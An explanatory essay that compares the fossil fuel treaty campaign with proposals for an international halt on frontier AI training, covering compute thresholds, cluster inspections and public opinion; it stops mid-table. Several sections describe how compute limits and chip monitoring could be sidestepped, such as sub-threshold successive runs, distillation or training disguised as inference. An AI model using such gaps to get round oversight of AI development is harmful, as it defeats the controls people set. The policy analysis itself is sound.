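# The Fossil Fuel Treaty campaign as a model for limiting frontier AI

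## What the Fossil Fuel Treaty campaign proposes and why it might matter for AI

The Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty is a proposed international agreement to stop the opening of new coal mines and oil and gas fields, wind down existing ones, and support the workers and countries that would lose income. It would limit extraction, whereas existing climate agreements limit emissions, which come mainly from burning fuel. Governments have not yet negotiated the treaty. The campaign behind it, the Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty Initiative (Treaty Initiative), started in 2020, and a small group of governments, at first mostly Pacific island states, has since joined.

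Since 2023, other campaigners have asked governments for a treaty to stop companies from building ever more capable artificial intelligence (AI). Like fossil fuels, the most capable AI comes from fairly few producers and reaches an enormous number of users, most of whom use it for ordinary purposes. The fossil fuel campaign has spent years considering how to restrain such producers.

### Limiting production and limiting use

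A government that wants less of something harmful can act on the people who use it, which economists call demand-side policy, or on the people who make it, which is supply-side policy. Australia does both with tobacco. It taxes each packet of cigarettes and bans smoking in restaurants, and it also prohibits producing tobacco without a licence.

Climate policy has been lopsided by comparison. Its main tools are the carbon tax, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted, and cap-and-trade, under which a government caps total emissions and lets firms trade permits to emit. Economists favoured these because a single price on emissions lets each firm find its own cheapest way to cut, so in a simple model the total cost is lowest. Diplomacy pushed in the same direction. Countries decide by consensus in the UN climate talks, and the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Five Ways a Fossil Fuel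 Treaty Complements Existing Global Climate Agreements* (2025) argues that this rule has let fossil fuel producers stall and dilute what others want. The Paris Agreement of 2015 does not contain the words oil, gas or coal. According to the International Bar Association's *Climate's coalition of the willing*, the outcomes of the UN talks have reflected the need to move away from these fuels only twice since 1995, in Glasgow in 2021 and in Dubai in 2023.

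Fergus Green and Richard Denniss argue for adding supply-side policy in *Cutting with both arms of the scissors* (2018). The title comes from the economist Alfred Marshall, who thought that supply and demand set prices together, just as both blades of a pair of scissors cut paper.

They argue that restricting both supply and demand can reduce the quantity of coal burned without making it cheap for everybody else. When a large country burns less coal, the world price falls and buyers elsewhere burn some of what that country left, but a cut in supply pushes the price up. A mine also costs a great deal to open and much less to run. Once it is open, its owners will keep digging at any price that covers the running cost, even one at which they would never have built it, and if they go bankrupt the next owner will dig instead. It is therefore easier to refuse permission before a mine is built.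 Extraction is also easier for governments to monitor, because it happens at a limited number of large sites where firms already measure what they extract for tax purposes, whereas emissions come from hundreds or thousands of power stations and factories and are hard to measure.

The political half of the argument is more speculative. Voters find carbon dioxide abstract but know that coal pollutes the air, and they expect a carbon price to raise their own bills. Green and Denniss suspected that voters would expect producers to bear the cost of a limit on extraction, and said somebody should test this. They also saw a chance to split the industry, because a ban on new mines protects the owners of existing ones from competition.

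Green and Denniss claimed only that supply-side policy should be used alongside other climate policies. The main worry is leakage, where other producers produce more and cancel part of the cut. The Ecofiscal Commission's *Arguments for and against "supply-side" climate policies* warns that Canada could lose much of the benefit of limiting its own production to leakage. In theory, a cut in supply leaks less than a cut in demand wherever buyers react to price more strongly than rival producers do. Green and Denniss thought this likely for coal but left the question open for oil and gas.

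### From Lofoten to the Treaty Initiative

Pacific island states were early to ask for limits on fossil fuel extraction. Their Suva Declaration of 2015 called for a moratorium on new coal mines, and Canada's National Observer reports that in 2016, 14 of them suggested a treaty to ban such mines. In August 2017, academics, analysts and activists met in Norway's Lofoten islands, where public opposition had kept out offshore oil development, and wrote the Lofoten Declaration. It called for an end to new fossil fuel development and a managed decline of existing production, with rich producers going first. More than 500 organisations signed it.

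Peter Newell and Andrew Simms, two researchers at the University of Sussex, gave the campaign its name when they proposed a "Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty" in the *Guardian* in October 2018. A year later, in *Towards a fossil fuel non-proliferation treaty*, Newell and Simms (2019) proposed that governments begin with a public count of the world's fossil fuel reserves, then agree who should stop producing first, and pay for clean energy in poorer countries through a Global Transition Fund. They presented the treaty as a complement to the Paris Agreement, and acknowledged the fear that a second negotiation might draw attention away from the first.

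Campaigners launched the Treaty Initiative at Climate Week in New York in September 2020. The Canadian environmentalist Tzeporah Berman was its chair, and Newell and Simms were on its steering committee. Within weeks, Vancouver became the first city to endorse the treaty, Trellis reported.

The proposal rests on three pillars:

- Governments would end the expansion of coal, oil and gas extraction.
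- They would wind down existing production, with a fair division of the burden between countries.
- They would provide for a just transition, meaning support for the workers, communities and countries that lose income when production ends.

### What the campaign took from the nuclear treaty

The pillars copy those of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return the nuclear powers agreed to work towards disarmament and share civilian nuclear technology. Newell and Simms wanted to borrow the NPT's principle of non-proliferation and its structure, and to use it as a precedent for speed, since diplomats agreed it in about three years in the middle of the cold war.

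Newell and Simms concede that disarmament under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been slow and that withdrawal is easy. They say the treaty's effectiveness matters less to their purpose than its form and pace. That sets aside a lot, because a treaty that governments conclude quickly and then half keep would not do much for the climate.

The interests involved also differ. The nuclear powers had a selfish reason to want the NPT, because it kept other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Most countries have at least some fossil fuel in the ground, and Newell and Simms want the rich producers to give up theirs first, which is nearly the reverse of the nuclear case. In *Towards fossil fuel disarmament*, Simms and Newell (2021) praised a second precedent, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which states without nuclear weapons had brought about after waiting decades for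 the nuclear powers to disarm. None of the nuclear powers has joined it. The Treaty Initiative, which began with countries that produce little or no fossil fuel, looks more like this second treaty than like its namesake, the NPT.

Newell and Simms adapted the third pillar of the NPT in a way that matters particularly for AI. The original pillar covers peaceful use of nuclear technology, which relies on the same physics as a bomb. Burning coal harms the climate whatever its purpose, so they changed the pillar to funding for a replacement. AI is closer to the nuclear case, because its milder and more dangerous forms are the same kind of technology.

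### Frontier AI and how companies make it

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. A company trains the model by running huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve the results. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Training and inference both take compute, the computing power of specialised chips, which engineers often count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and frontier scaling means making them more capable with more compute and better methods. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identifies the sharp growth in compute as a key cause of the current wave of AI.

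A training run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would take 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a week, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants a halt. In 2025 those chips cost around $500,000, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, and about 30 models had by then used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is a thousand times as large and would take the same 16 chips about nineteen years. Companies finish one in months by running many thousands of chips together.

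Frontier training is a kind of heavy industry, and people who want to limit AI tend to start with its physical infrastructure. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips, on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and that satellites can see the data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares the chips to uranium, another input that is hard to produce and so might be possible to regulate. Green and Denniss made much the same point about mines and oil fields. But each improvement in algorithms lets a developer reach a given level of capability with less compute, so training gets easier to hide in a way that coal mining does not. Miotti expects that this could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

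### Who wants a halt, and who does not

Most of the campaigns of 2025 and 2026 aim at superintelligence, AI that would be vastly more capable than people. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably. They included leading AI scientists, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

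ControlAI, a non-profit founded and run by Andrea Miotti, lobbies legislators for a ban. Miotti counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who have warned of the danger and called for binding limits. MIRI published its draft agreement in November 2025. The opening article is modelled on the NPT, and the first parties would be the United States and China. In September 2026, American lawmakers introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), which goes further than the conditional ban in the Statement.

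They argue that nobody knows how to keep such a system under control, and that competition stops any one company or country from holding back alone. MIRI calls this a coordination problem and sees a treaty as the solution.

Opponents expect a treaty to fail because of the same rivalry that campaigners say makes it necessary. AI brings economic and military advantages, and a country that stops developing it may hand them to one that does not. PauseAI, a group that wants an international pause, admits in its *Theory of Change* that politicians who understood the risks might still refuse to slow their own industry. Miotti acknowledges tense competition with China and little appetite in Washington for cooperation, but answers that people said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, yet no one has used a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. This is thin evidence that treaties work, since 23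 of those years passed before the NPT existed.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) says rapid progress on global rules may become feasible only in a crisis. MIRI partly agrees, listing a crisis or near miss among the events that could create political will quickly. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

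Other critics think a halt has the wrong target. Some would regulate what people do with AI and leave developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reject both that approach and rules for particular models, and would instead regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* warns about who ends up with the power, citing the Interstate Commerce Commission. The United States created the commission to restrain the railways, but the railways may have ended up using it against their competitors. AI companies could likewise use the political will that campaigners gather for a halt to their own advantage.

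Another objection is that a halt would give up some of AI's benefits. MIRI's draft would still permit narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation, and an earlier treaty proposal in TIME would not have restricted any AI that existed at the time. But people would still lose whatever good the next general-purpose models might have done.

### Frontier scaling as new extraction

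Governments might be able to treat frontier scaling the way the Treaty Initiative treats new extraction, and ordinary AI use the way climate policy treats energy use. Companies would keep running existing models for their customers, much as existing power stations keep supplying homes, but they would not get permission for the next, larger training run.

The best reason to take the idea seriously is the argument about mines and sunk costs. A frontier model is expensive to train and cheap to run. Unlike a barrel of oil, it isn't used up, and anyone who has the file can copy it. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor inference, either by detecting forbidden work on the chips or by checking that the chips run only approved models. Not training the model would cost far less. Governments have so far tended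 to act after a model exists, by controlling access to it. After Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because of its skill at cyberattacks, the Trump administration set up voluntary reviews before deployment and then, Miotti reports, used export controls to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's models.

The comparison is weakest on where the harm occurs. Coal damages the climate when it is burned, so the Treaty Initiative seeks to limit extraction in order to end the burning as well. Supporters of an AI halt mostly fear models that do not exist yet, and many of them do not object to the use of today's models. They want to limit the production of new models while still allowing the use of existing ones, and the fossil fuel campaign has never sought that kind of limit.

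Nobody in the AI debate seems to have cited the Fossil Fuel Treaty as a model. Searches of the web, academic papers and news up to December 2026 found no campaigner or scholar who does. Advocates of limits on AI look first to weapons treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) builds on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and PauseAI cites the bans on blinding lasers and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Those who draw on climate policy borrow other parts of it. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) recommends a price, a tool the Treaty Initiative finds insufficient. Resources' *Four lessons from energy and climate policy for governing artificial intelligence* likens policies to spread the benefits of AI to those that protect communities during the energy transition, an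 idea close to the treaty's third pillar.

The closest link between the treaty campaign and AI is the writer Naomi Klein, who signed a public letter in support of the fossil fuel treaty in 2018. In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), she calls the fight against unchecked AI development the "most unifying struggle" of her life, but accepts that smaller and more specialised uses of AI can be good.

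One likely reason for the silence is that AI campaigners use precedents to show that a treaty is possible. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a writer who has proposed a treaty explains that historical analogies are meant to show that such things "have been done before to some extent". The Fossil Fuel Treaty can't serve that purpose because it hasn't been adopted.

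## Drawing the line between new frontier training and existing AI use

A ban on expansion depends on what counts as new. The fossil fuel campaign mostly uses a cutoff date. A field that nobody had approved by that date counts as new, while one that is already producing does not. AI proposals mostly use a size threshold, which creates problems that the fossil fuel campaign does not have.

### Where the fossil fuel line falls

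The best-known support for the Treaty Initiative's line comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises mostly rich countries. The IEA's *Net Zero by 2050* (2021) describes how the world could reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 and have a good chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. Axios' *IEA* (2021) reported that the scenario has "no new oil and gas fields approved for development" beyond projects to which companies had already committed in 2021. The scenario is stricter on coal and needs no new mines "or mine extensions", according to Energy News Bulletin's *Net zero requires "immediate" halt of new fossil fuel projects*. IISD's *Zeroing In*, a guide for investors from a Canadian think tank, explains that oil and gas fields commonly produce for 15 or 20 years, so fields already open or under development could meet the remaining demand.

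This finding is conditional, though newspapers have often reported it as an instruction to stop drilling. The agency assumed that demand would fall steeply and then worked out how much supply the world would need. Evans (2025), in *IEA reiterates ‘no new oil and gas needed’*, reports that the agency repeated the result in September 2025 and put more weight on the condition. If demand does not fall that fast, the world will need new fields, because the old ones run down quickly. The agency estimates that without further investment, oil output would drop by 8% a year and gas output by 9% a year over the next decade, according to Argus Media. To keep production at current levels, according to the IEA's *The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates*, companies would need more than 45 million barrels a day from new fields by 2050, which is about eight times what Brazil and Norway produce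 together.

The 1.5°C goal behind the finding has also become harder to reach. In the agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, warming returns to 1.5°C by 2100 only after decades of overshoot that reach 1.7°C, and Evans (2026), in *IEA*, adds that the world is on course for at least 2.4°C. The finding therefore supports the treaty's line only in part. It shows that a world on a 1.5°C path could manage without new fields, but not that refusing new fields would put the world on that path. To argue that it would, the campaign has to rely on Green and Denniss's arguments about prices and sunk costs.

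Oil projects also take so long that governments have to choose when a project stops being new. Evans reports that a new exploration licence takes nearly 20 years on average to deliver oil or gas: about five years to find the field, eight to appraise it and approve its development, and six to build the infrastructure. The IEA's scenario draws the line at approval, so a field that hasn't been approved for development counts as new even if the company got its licence years ago. The Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance (BOGA), a club of governments, draws the line at the licence. Its core members promise to end new licensing, but a company that got its licence the day before licensing ended could still open a field two decades later.

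Extending an oil field is harder to classify. Even in the IEA's scenario, companies keep investing in approved fields to slow their decline, and a new well on an old field can be maintenance or growth. Britain's government announced in November 2025 that it would issue no licences to explore for new fields but would let companies drill on or near existing ones. The treaty campaign has not settled such cases. Derler, van Asselt and colleagues, writing in *Treaty Options Papers*, a series for the Treaty Initiative, describe a ban on new mines and fields as one possible commitment among several, and say negotiators could apply the treaty to any stage from exploration to consumption.

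### Four possible lines for AI

A date alone would not work for AI unless governments wanted to stop all training. Universities and companies train small models all the time, and most supporters of a halt are happy for them to continue. Governments could instead sort training runs by how much compute they use, what equipment they run on, what the resulting model can do, or what it is for.

Thresholds are usually based on training compute because a developer can estimate it before starting. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Act allows such training but requires the developer to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a lower figure, 10<sup>23</sup>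 FLOP, as a sign that a model producing text, speech, images or video is general-purpose. Developers of those models have lighter duties, such as documentation.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has lower thresholds and attaches a ban to them:

- Governments would prohibit any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.
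- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a developer would have to report the run in advance and open its code and data to inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve it in writing.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, anyone could train a model without asking or telling anybody.
- Further training of a finished model would have its own limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which would also apply to every model that existed before the agreement.

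The upper limit is slightly below the roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using these models, but no company could train another like them. The drafters set the limit this low to leave a margin for better algorithms. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required navies to scrap existing ships. They describe their numbers as guesses that need more study.

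A limit on equipment would make the limit on compute easier to enforce. Within 120 days, governments would have to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a declared and monitored facility. Chips in different places would count as one cluster if fast links connect them. MIRI compares 16 chips to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Those chips would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so a developer outside the monitored facilities could do small runs, but a forbidden one would be impractical. A lower number would be safer but harder to enforce. The drafters think inspectors could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips quite easily, but might struggle to find those with fewer than 100.

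The drafters would prefer to limit what models can do. They chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and by the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, the model exists. Capability tests therefore have a supporting role, in which the agreement's technical body could test models trained within the limits and use the results to revise those limits. The EU Act also allows some judgement, since the Commission can designate a model below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach.

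Purpose is the broadest and vaguest way to draw the line. *Article I*, in a version of the draft on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, forbids governments to develop superintelligence "by any means" or to permit activities that "materially advance" towards it. A developer could easily deny having that aim, so the draft would treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Purpose is more useful as a reason for exemptions. For example, the technical body could allow runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for self-driving cars or medical technology.

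### Three training runs compared

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Suppose run A trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 830 billion tokens, which takes about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Run B trains a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Run C takes 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, roughly the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B, a model OpenAI released for anyone to download in 2025.

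| Rule | Run A (5 × 10<sup>21</sup>) | Run B (5 × 10<sup>23</sup>) | Run C (5 × 10<sup>24</sup>) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's limit on compute | Free | Allowed with approval and monitoring | Prohibited |
| MIRI's limit on clusters | Under 4 days on 16 unmonitored chips | A year on 16 chips, so in practice needs a monitored cluster | Ten years on 16 chips, so needs a monitored cluster |
| EU AI Act | Probably not a general-purpose model | General-purpose model with lighter duties | Same duties as run B |

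The two sets of rules differ most on run C. MIRI's draft would prohibit it, while in Europe it falls below the threshold for presuming systemic risk. A frontier run above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would still be legal in Europe, but its developer would have the heavier duties.

The table can't show how lines based on capability or purpose would classify these runs, because compute doesn't determine a model's capabilities or purpose. If run A produced a specialised model that could help design a virus, a capability test might catch it, although a compute limit would not. Run C could get an exemption if its purpose were medical. Run B's classification would also change if it were further training of an existing model, because it would then be five times over the limit.

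### Algorithms that need less compute

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, according to 2024 research that the draft agreement relies on. At that rate, a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP two years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today. A fixed limit would then allow models about as capable as those now close to the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk.

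If the technical body lowered the limit threefold each year to keep up, the limit would go from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in just over four years, and 16 chips can finish a run of that size in a week. Governments would then have to police clusters too small for them to find, and the drafters expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own.

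In reply, the drafters propose that governments control or prohibit research on training methods that greatly increase the capability of general-purpose models or greatly reduce the compute they need. Developers could use only approved techniques in runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* goes further and restricts any improvement to the capability or efficiency of frontier methods, as well as research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The drafters acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it could work because the leading AI companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff, but they note that a few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop an alternative kind of AI.

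This demands much more than the fossil fuel treaty does. A government can refuse a new oil field without restricting what geologists study, and better drilling technology doesn't change whether a field counts as new. A compute threshold for AI stays effective only if algorithms stop improving or governments keep revising it.

### Further training and longer inference

A company can also improve a model it already has by training it further, as DeepSeek did when it made its reasoning model, R1, from V3. The drafters estimate that R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, compared with 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> for V3. These estimates are rounded, so the difference is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the extra training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which the draft would prohibit.

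Further training is like extending an existing oil field. The drafters are stricter about it than the IEA is about such extensions, and set a limit ten times lower than for a new model. But the limit applies to each run, and the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could make a series of changes, each just below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and report none of them. The EU Act avoids this in principle by counting compute cumulatively. Its total includes fine-tuning, a form of further training, and generating artificial training data before release.

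Some capability gains need no new training. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and its answers tend to improve if it can write for longer. In August 2025, OpenAI tested its gpt-oss-120B model on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school pupils. The model got about half of the questions right at its lowest reasoning setting and more than 90% at its highest.

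A limit on training does not restrict this gain, and the drafters accept that. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer, and that controls on inference would be more invasive. Their technical body would watch for new ways to get more capability out of old models. But they think governments would also need controls on inference for a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research.

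That makes the starting date important. Companies have trained stronger models since August 2025, including Anthropic's Mythos. An agreement that took effect now on the draft's terms would treat Mythos as an existing model. Each year of delay adds more models that the agreement would protect, and makes the drafters' judgement about inference less likely to still hold.

### Copying a strong model into a smaller one

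Distillation passes on a strong model's abilities by training a smaller model on its answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a version of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, after training it further on about 800,000 examples, largely produced by DeepSeek's own models. The distilled model had 32 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for R1. It solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 edition of the same mathematics contest, while R1 solved 79.8%.

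This took very little compute. Even if each example ran to 20,000 tokens and the model saw each one twice, the six-operations rule gives about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which is below even the draft's reporting threshold.

The draft's training rules do not single out distillation. Above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, inspectors would see the training data and could refuse approval, but below that level governments would have to rely on the restrictions on research. How much this gap matters depends on the purpose of the halt. A small model trained only on a larger one's answers is usually somewhat less capable than the larger one, so distillation mostly spreads abilities that already exist. A government that only wants to prevent superintelligence might tolerate this, at least while existing models are far from superintelligent. But once one strong model was available to copy, a limit on compute would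 do little to keep a skill such as cyberattacks out of many hands.

### Chips that do both jobs

A coal mine is easy to tell apart from a power station, but the same AI chips can both train models and run them. An inspector who finds a large data centre therefore knows only that its owner could be training a model there. MIRI's drafters considered destroying existing chips or ending production of new ones, but rejected both because people would lose the benefits of ordinary AI.

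Inspectors would monitor what the chips do. With the algorithms of 2025, chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that run one, so slow cables between them would allow inference but prevent large-scale training. Inspectors could also use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it truthfully. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

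Training and inference are harder to tell apart than the cables suggest. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models, the model spends much of the time generating answers for a program or another model to score. From the outside, that part of training looks like inference. Monitoring built into the chips might give a clearer view, but the draft agreement cites a 2024 estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop, and the drafters knew of no significant progress since. Until secure versions are ready, they would rely on inspectors at the sites.

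Even perfect monitoring would leave the chips in place. A government that abandoned the agreement could use them for training at once, whereas without them it might need a decade or more to build the necessary industry. The drafters accept a shorter warning time so that the chips can stay in use.

### Burned once or copied without limit

The harm from oil grows roughly in proportion to the quantity. If a country opens a field in breach of a treaty, it adds that field's emissions to the total, but the other members' restraint still reduces the harm. The harm from a trained model isn't limited in this way, because its owner can run copies on every available chip. The drafters treat a single superintelligence outside the agreement as comparable in danger to a large nuclear war, so by their reasoning one successful breach would defeat the agreement's purpose. A halt with that purpose therefore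 has much less room for exemptions and cheating than a fossil fuel treaty.

Copying also makes some mistakes permanent, because governments can't recall a model once its developer has published it for download. The drafters consider it infeasible to stop people from using the powerful models already in circulation, and hope only to prevent large changes to them.

A halt on new frontier training would be easier for ordinary users to bear than a halt on new oil fields, because models don't run down as oil fields do. A ban on new fields gradually becomes a phase-out, and people face shortages and higher prices if demand doesn't fall as fast. Under a ban on new frontier training, a hospital or a software company could keep using its current model indefinitely.

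AI hardware usually wears out within a few years. The draft would let factories keep making AI chips to replace old ones and to allow a modest expansion for approved uses, with a possible cap on annual production. Governments would have to permit a steady supply of chips to keep today's models running, and those same chips could be used to train a forbidden model.

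## Making frontier training illegitimate without discrediting ordinary AI

A government that refused a new training run would have to defend the refusal to people who use AI every day. The Treaty Initiative has a similar difficulty, since almost everyone who supports it still uses oil and gas. Fossil fuel campaigners have dealt with this by blaming the companies that extract the fuel and mostly avoiding criticism of drivers and householders.

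### How extraction became a moral issue

The divestment campaign, which urges institutions to sell their fossil fuel investments, did much of this work before the Treaty Initiative existed. *What Drives Norm Success?* (Blondeel, Colgan and Van de Graaf, 2019) traces the campaign to 2011, when students at Swarthmore College asked the college to sell its coal shares. They copied the tactic from the 1980s campaign against apartheid South Africa. In 2012, the American environmentalist Bill McKibben brought the idea to a wide audience in *Rolling Stone*, where he wrote that "movements require enemies" and named the fossil fuel industry as the main one.

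A university could sell its fossil fuel shares without using any less energy, so students could join the campaign without giving up flying. The organisers said openly that the money was secondary. They wrote on the Fossil Free website that they succeed when they weaken public acceptance of the industry, whether or not an institution divests.

Fergus Green, who made the case for supply-side policy with Denniss, argued in 2018 that campaigns against fossil fuels would win more support than campaigns about climate change in general. Green says these campaigns spread an anti-fossil fuel norm, a shared belief that a specific act, such as opening a coal mine, is wrong. In *Anti-fossil fuel norms*, a summary for the British think tank IPPR, Green compares the campaigners with the abolitionists who boycotted slave-grown sugar.

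Green reasons that a coal mine is more concrete than a temperature target, harms the people who live near it, and has an owner. Climate change looks like a side effect of billions of people's everyday activity, which makes it hard to be angry with anyone. McKibben could point instead to six oil and gas companies whose reserves would use up more than a quarter of the carbon that the world could still emit while keeping warming to 2°C. Local harm brings in allies who may care little about the climate, such as farmers and churches, and local fights can produce small victories that keep people motivated. Green adds that innovation in energy had made conditions more favourable than in the 1990s. Green offered all this as a theory and left the detailed testing to others.

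Blondeel and colleagues examined a related idea, that a norm spreads when it also solves a problem decision makers already have. One of their examples is the campaign against fossil fuel subsidies. G7 leaders passed over the subject in 1994, when they had no pressing budget problems. The G20 promised to phase the subsidies out in 2009, because governments needed to cut spending after the financial crisis. Allies in such a campaign need not share its values. They call one version of this "Baptists and bootleggers", after the preachers and smugglers who both supported alcohol prohibition. Blondeel and colleagues studied only two campaigns, to see whether the theory was plausible, so their work can't show how often such alliances succeed.

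### What the stigma changed

By May 2019, 1,056 institutions with $8.77 trillion in assets had joined the divestment movement. Little of that money had ever been in fossil fuels, and almost 85% of the commitments came from governments, charities, religious bodies, foundations and educational institutions. Blondeel and colleagues found no systematic evidence that the campaign had raised the industry's cost of capital.

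Commercial investors began to pay attention around 2015, when Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, warned that fossil fuel assets could lose their value. In 2019 Norway's government announced that the country's sovereign wealth fund would sell its shares in roughly 150 oil and gas companies, saying it wanted to reduce the country's exposure to the oil price. Expectations about prices may drive decisions like this more than shame does. Subsidies likewise fell partly because oil got cheaper.

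The divestment campaign's effect on public debate is easier to see. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman used software to analyze 42,000 news articles about climate change from 2011 to 2015. They reported in The Conversation that divestment grew quickly as a topic and that milder ideas, such as a carbon tax, then got more attention. But news coverage is a poor measure of what readers came to believe.

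Licensing decisions are closest to what the fossil fuel treaty is meant to change. In *The logic of fossil fuel bans*, Green (2018) observed that national bans on fossil fuel activities, once taboo, were increasingly common, and explained their spread by a changing sense of what is appropriate. Blondeel and Van de Graaf were less convinced after comparing the four largest coal producers in *Toward a global coal mining moratorium?* (2018). China and the United States had both temporarily stopped approving new coal mining leases, but China mainly wanted to protect its coal companies from overcapacity and low prices, and the American government mainly wanted a fair return on publicly owned coal. Such bans were also easy to reverse.

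According to a Commons Library review of campaign tactics, evidence on which tactics work best is still missing or conflicting. Judging by this record, stigma can widen what politicians are willing to discuss, but governments tend to act when they also have another reason to.

### How well frontier training fits

A threshold in FLOP does not work as a slogan the way "No new coal mines" does. AI campaigners therefore talk about superintelligence, which is easier to grasp, though no company has built it yet.

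The harm is also hard to see. Nobody living near a data centre can tell when a training run starts, and the harms campaigners fear most would come later, from a more capable model. Climate campaigners had the same problem with future warming and addressed it by talking about air pollution.

It is easier to find someone to blame, because only a few companies train frontier models and some of their employees have condemned the work. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, said the risk from present models is low but put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at above 10%. Campaigners for a halt need this distinction between today's models and later ones.

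The fossil fuel strategy could backfire when campaigners look for allies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 American adults in September 2026. About 8 in 10 thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. Job losses would be an obvious problem to link to a halt, but workers are replaced when employers use AI, and existing models can already replace some of them. A truck driver in Minnesota told the reporters that his main worry was self-driving trucks. If campaigners recruit people like him, they will gain supporters who object to ordinary AI more than to the next training run.

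### What Americans want from a halt

Americans have been using AI more while worrying about it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share who never use it in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that half of the 5,154 adults surveyed in summer 2026 described themselves as worried about AI, as did 48% of daily users.

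Pollsters have also asked about building more powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, defined the main terms for respondents before questioning them for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute had respondents choose between pairs of policies. The firm Data for Progress asked about the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and Common Dreams reported the result.

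| Poll | Sample | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
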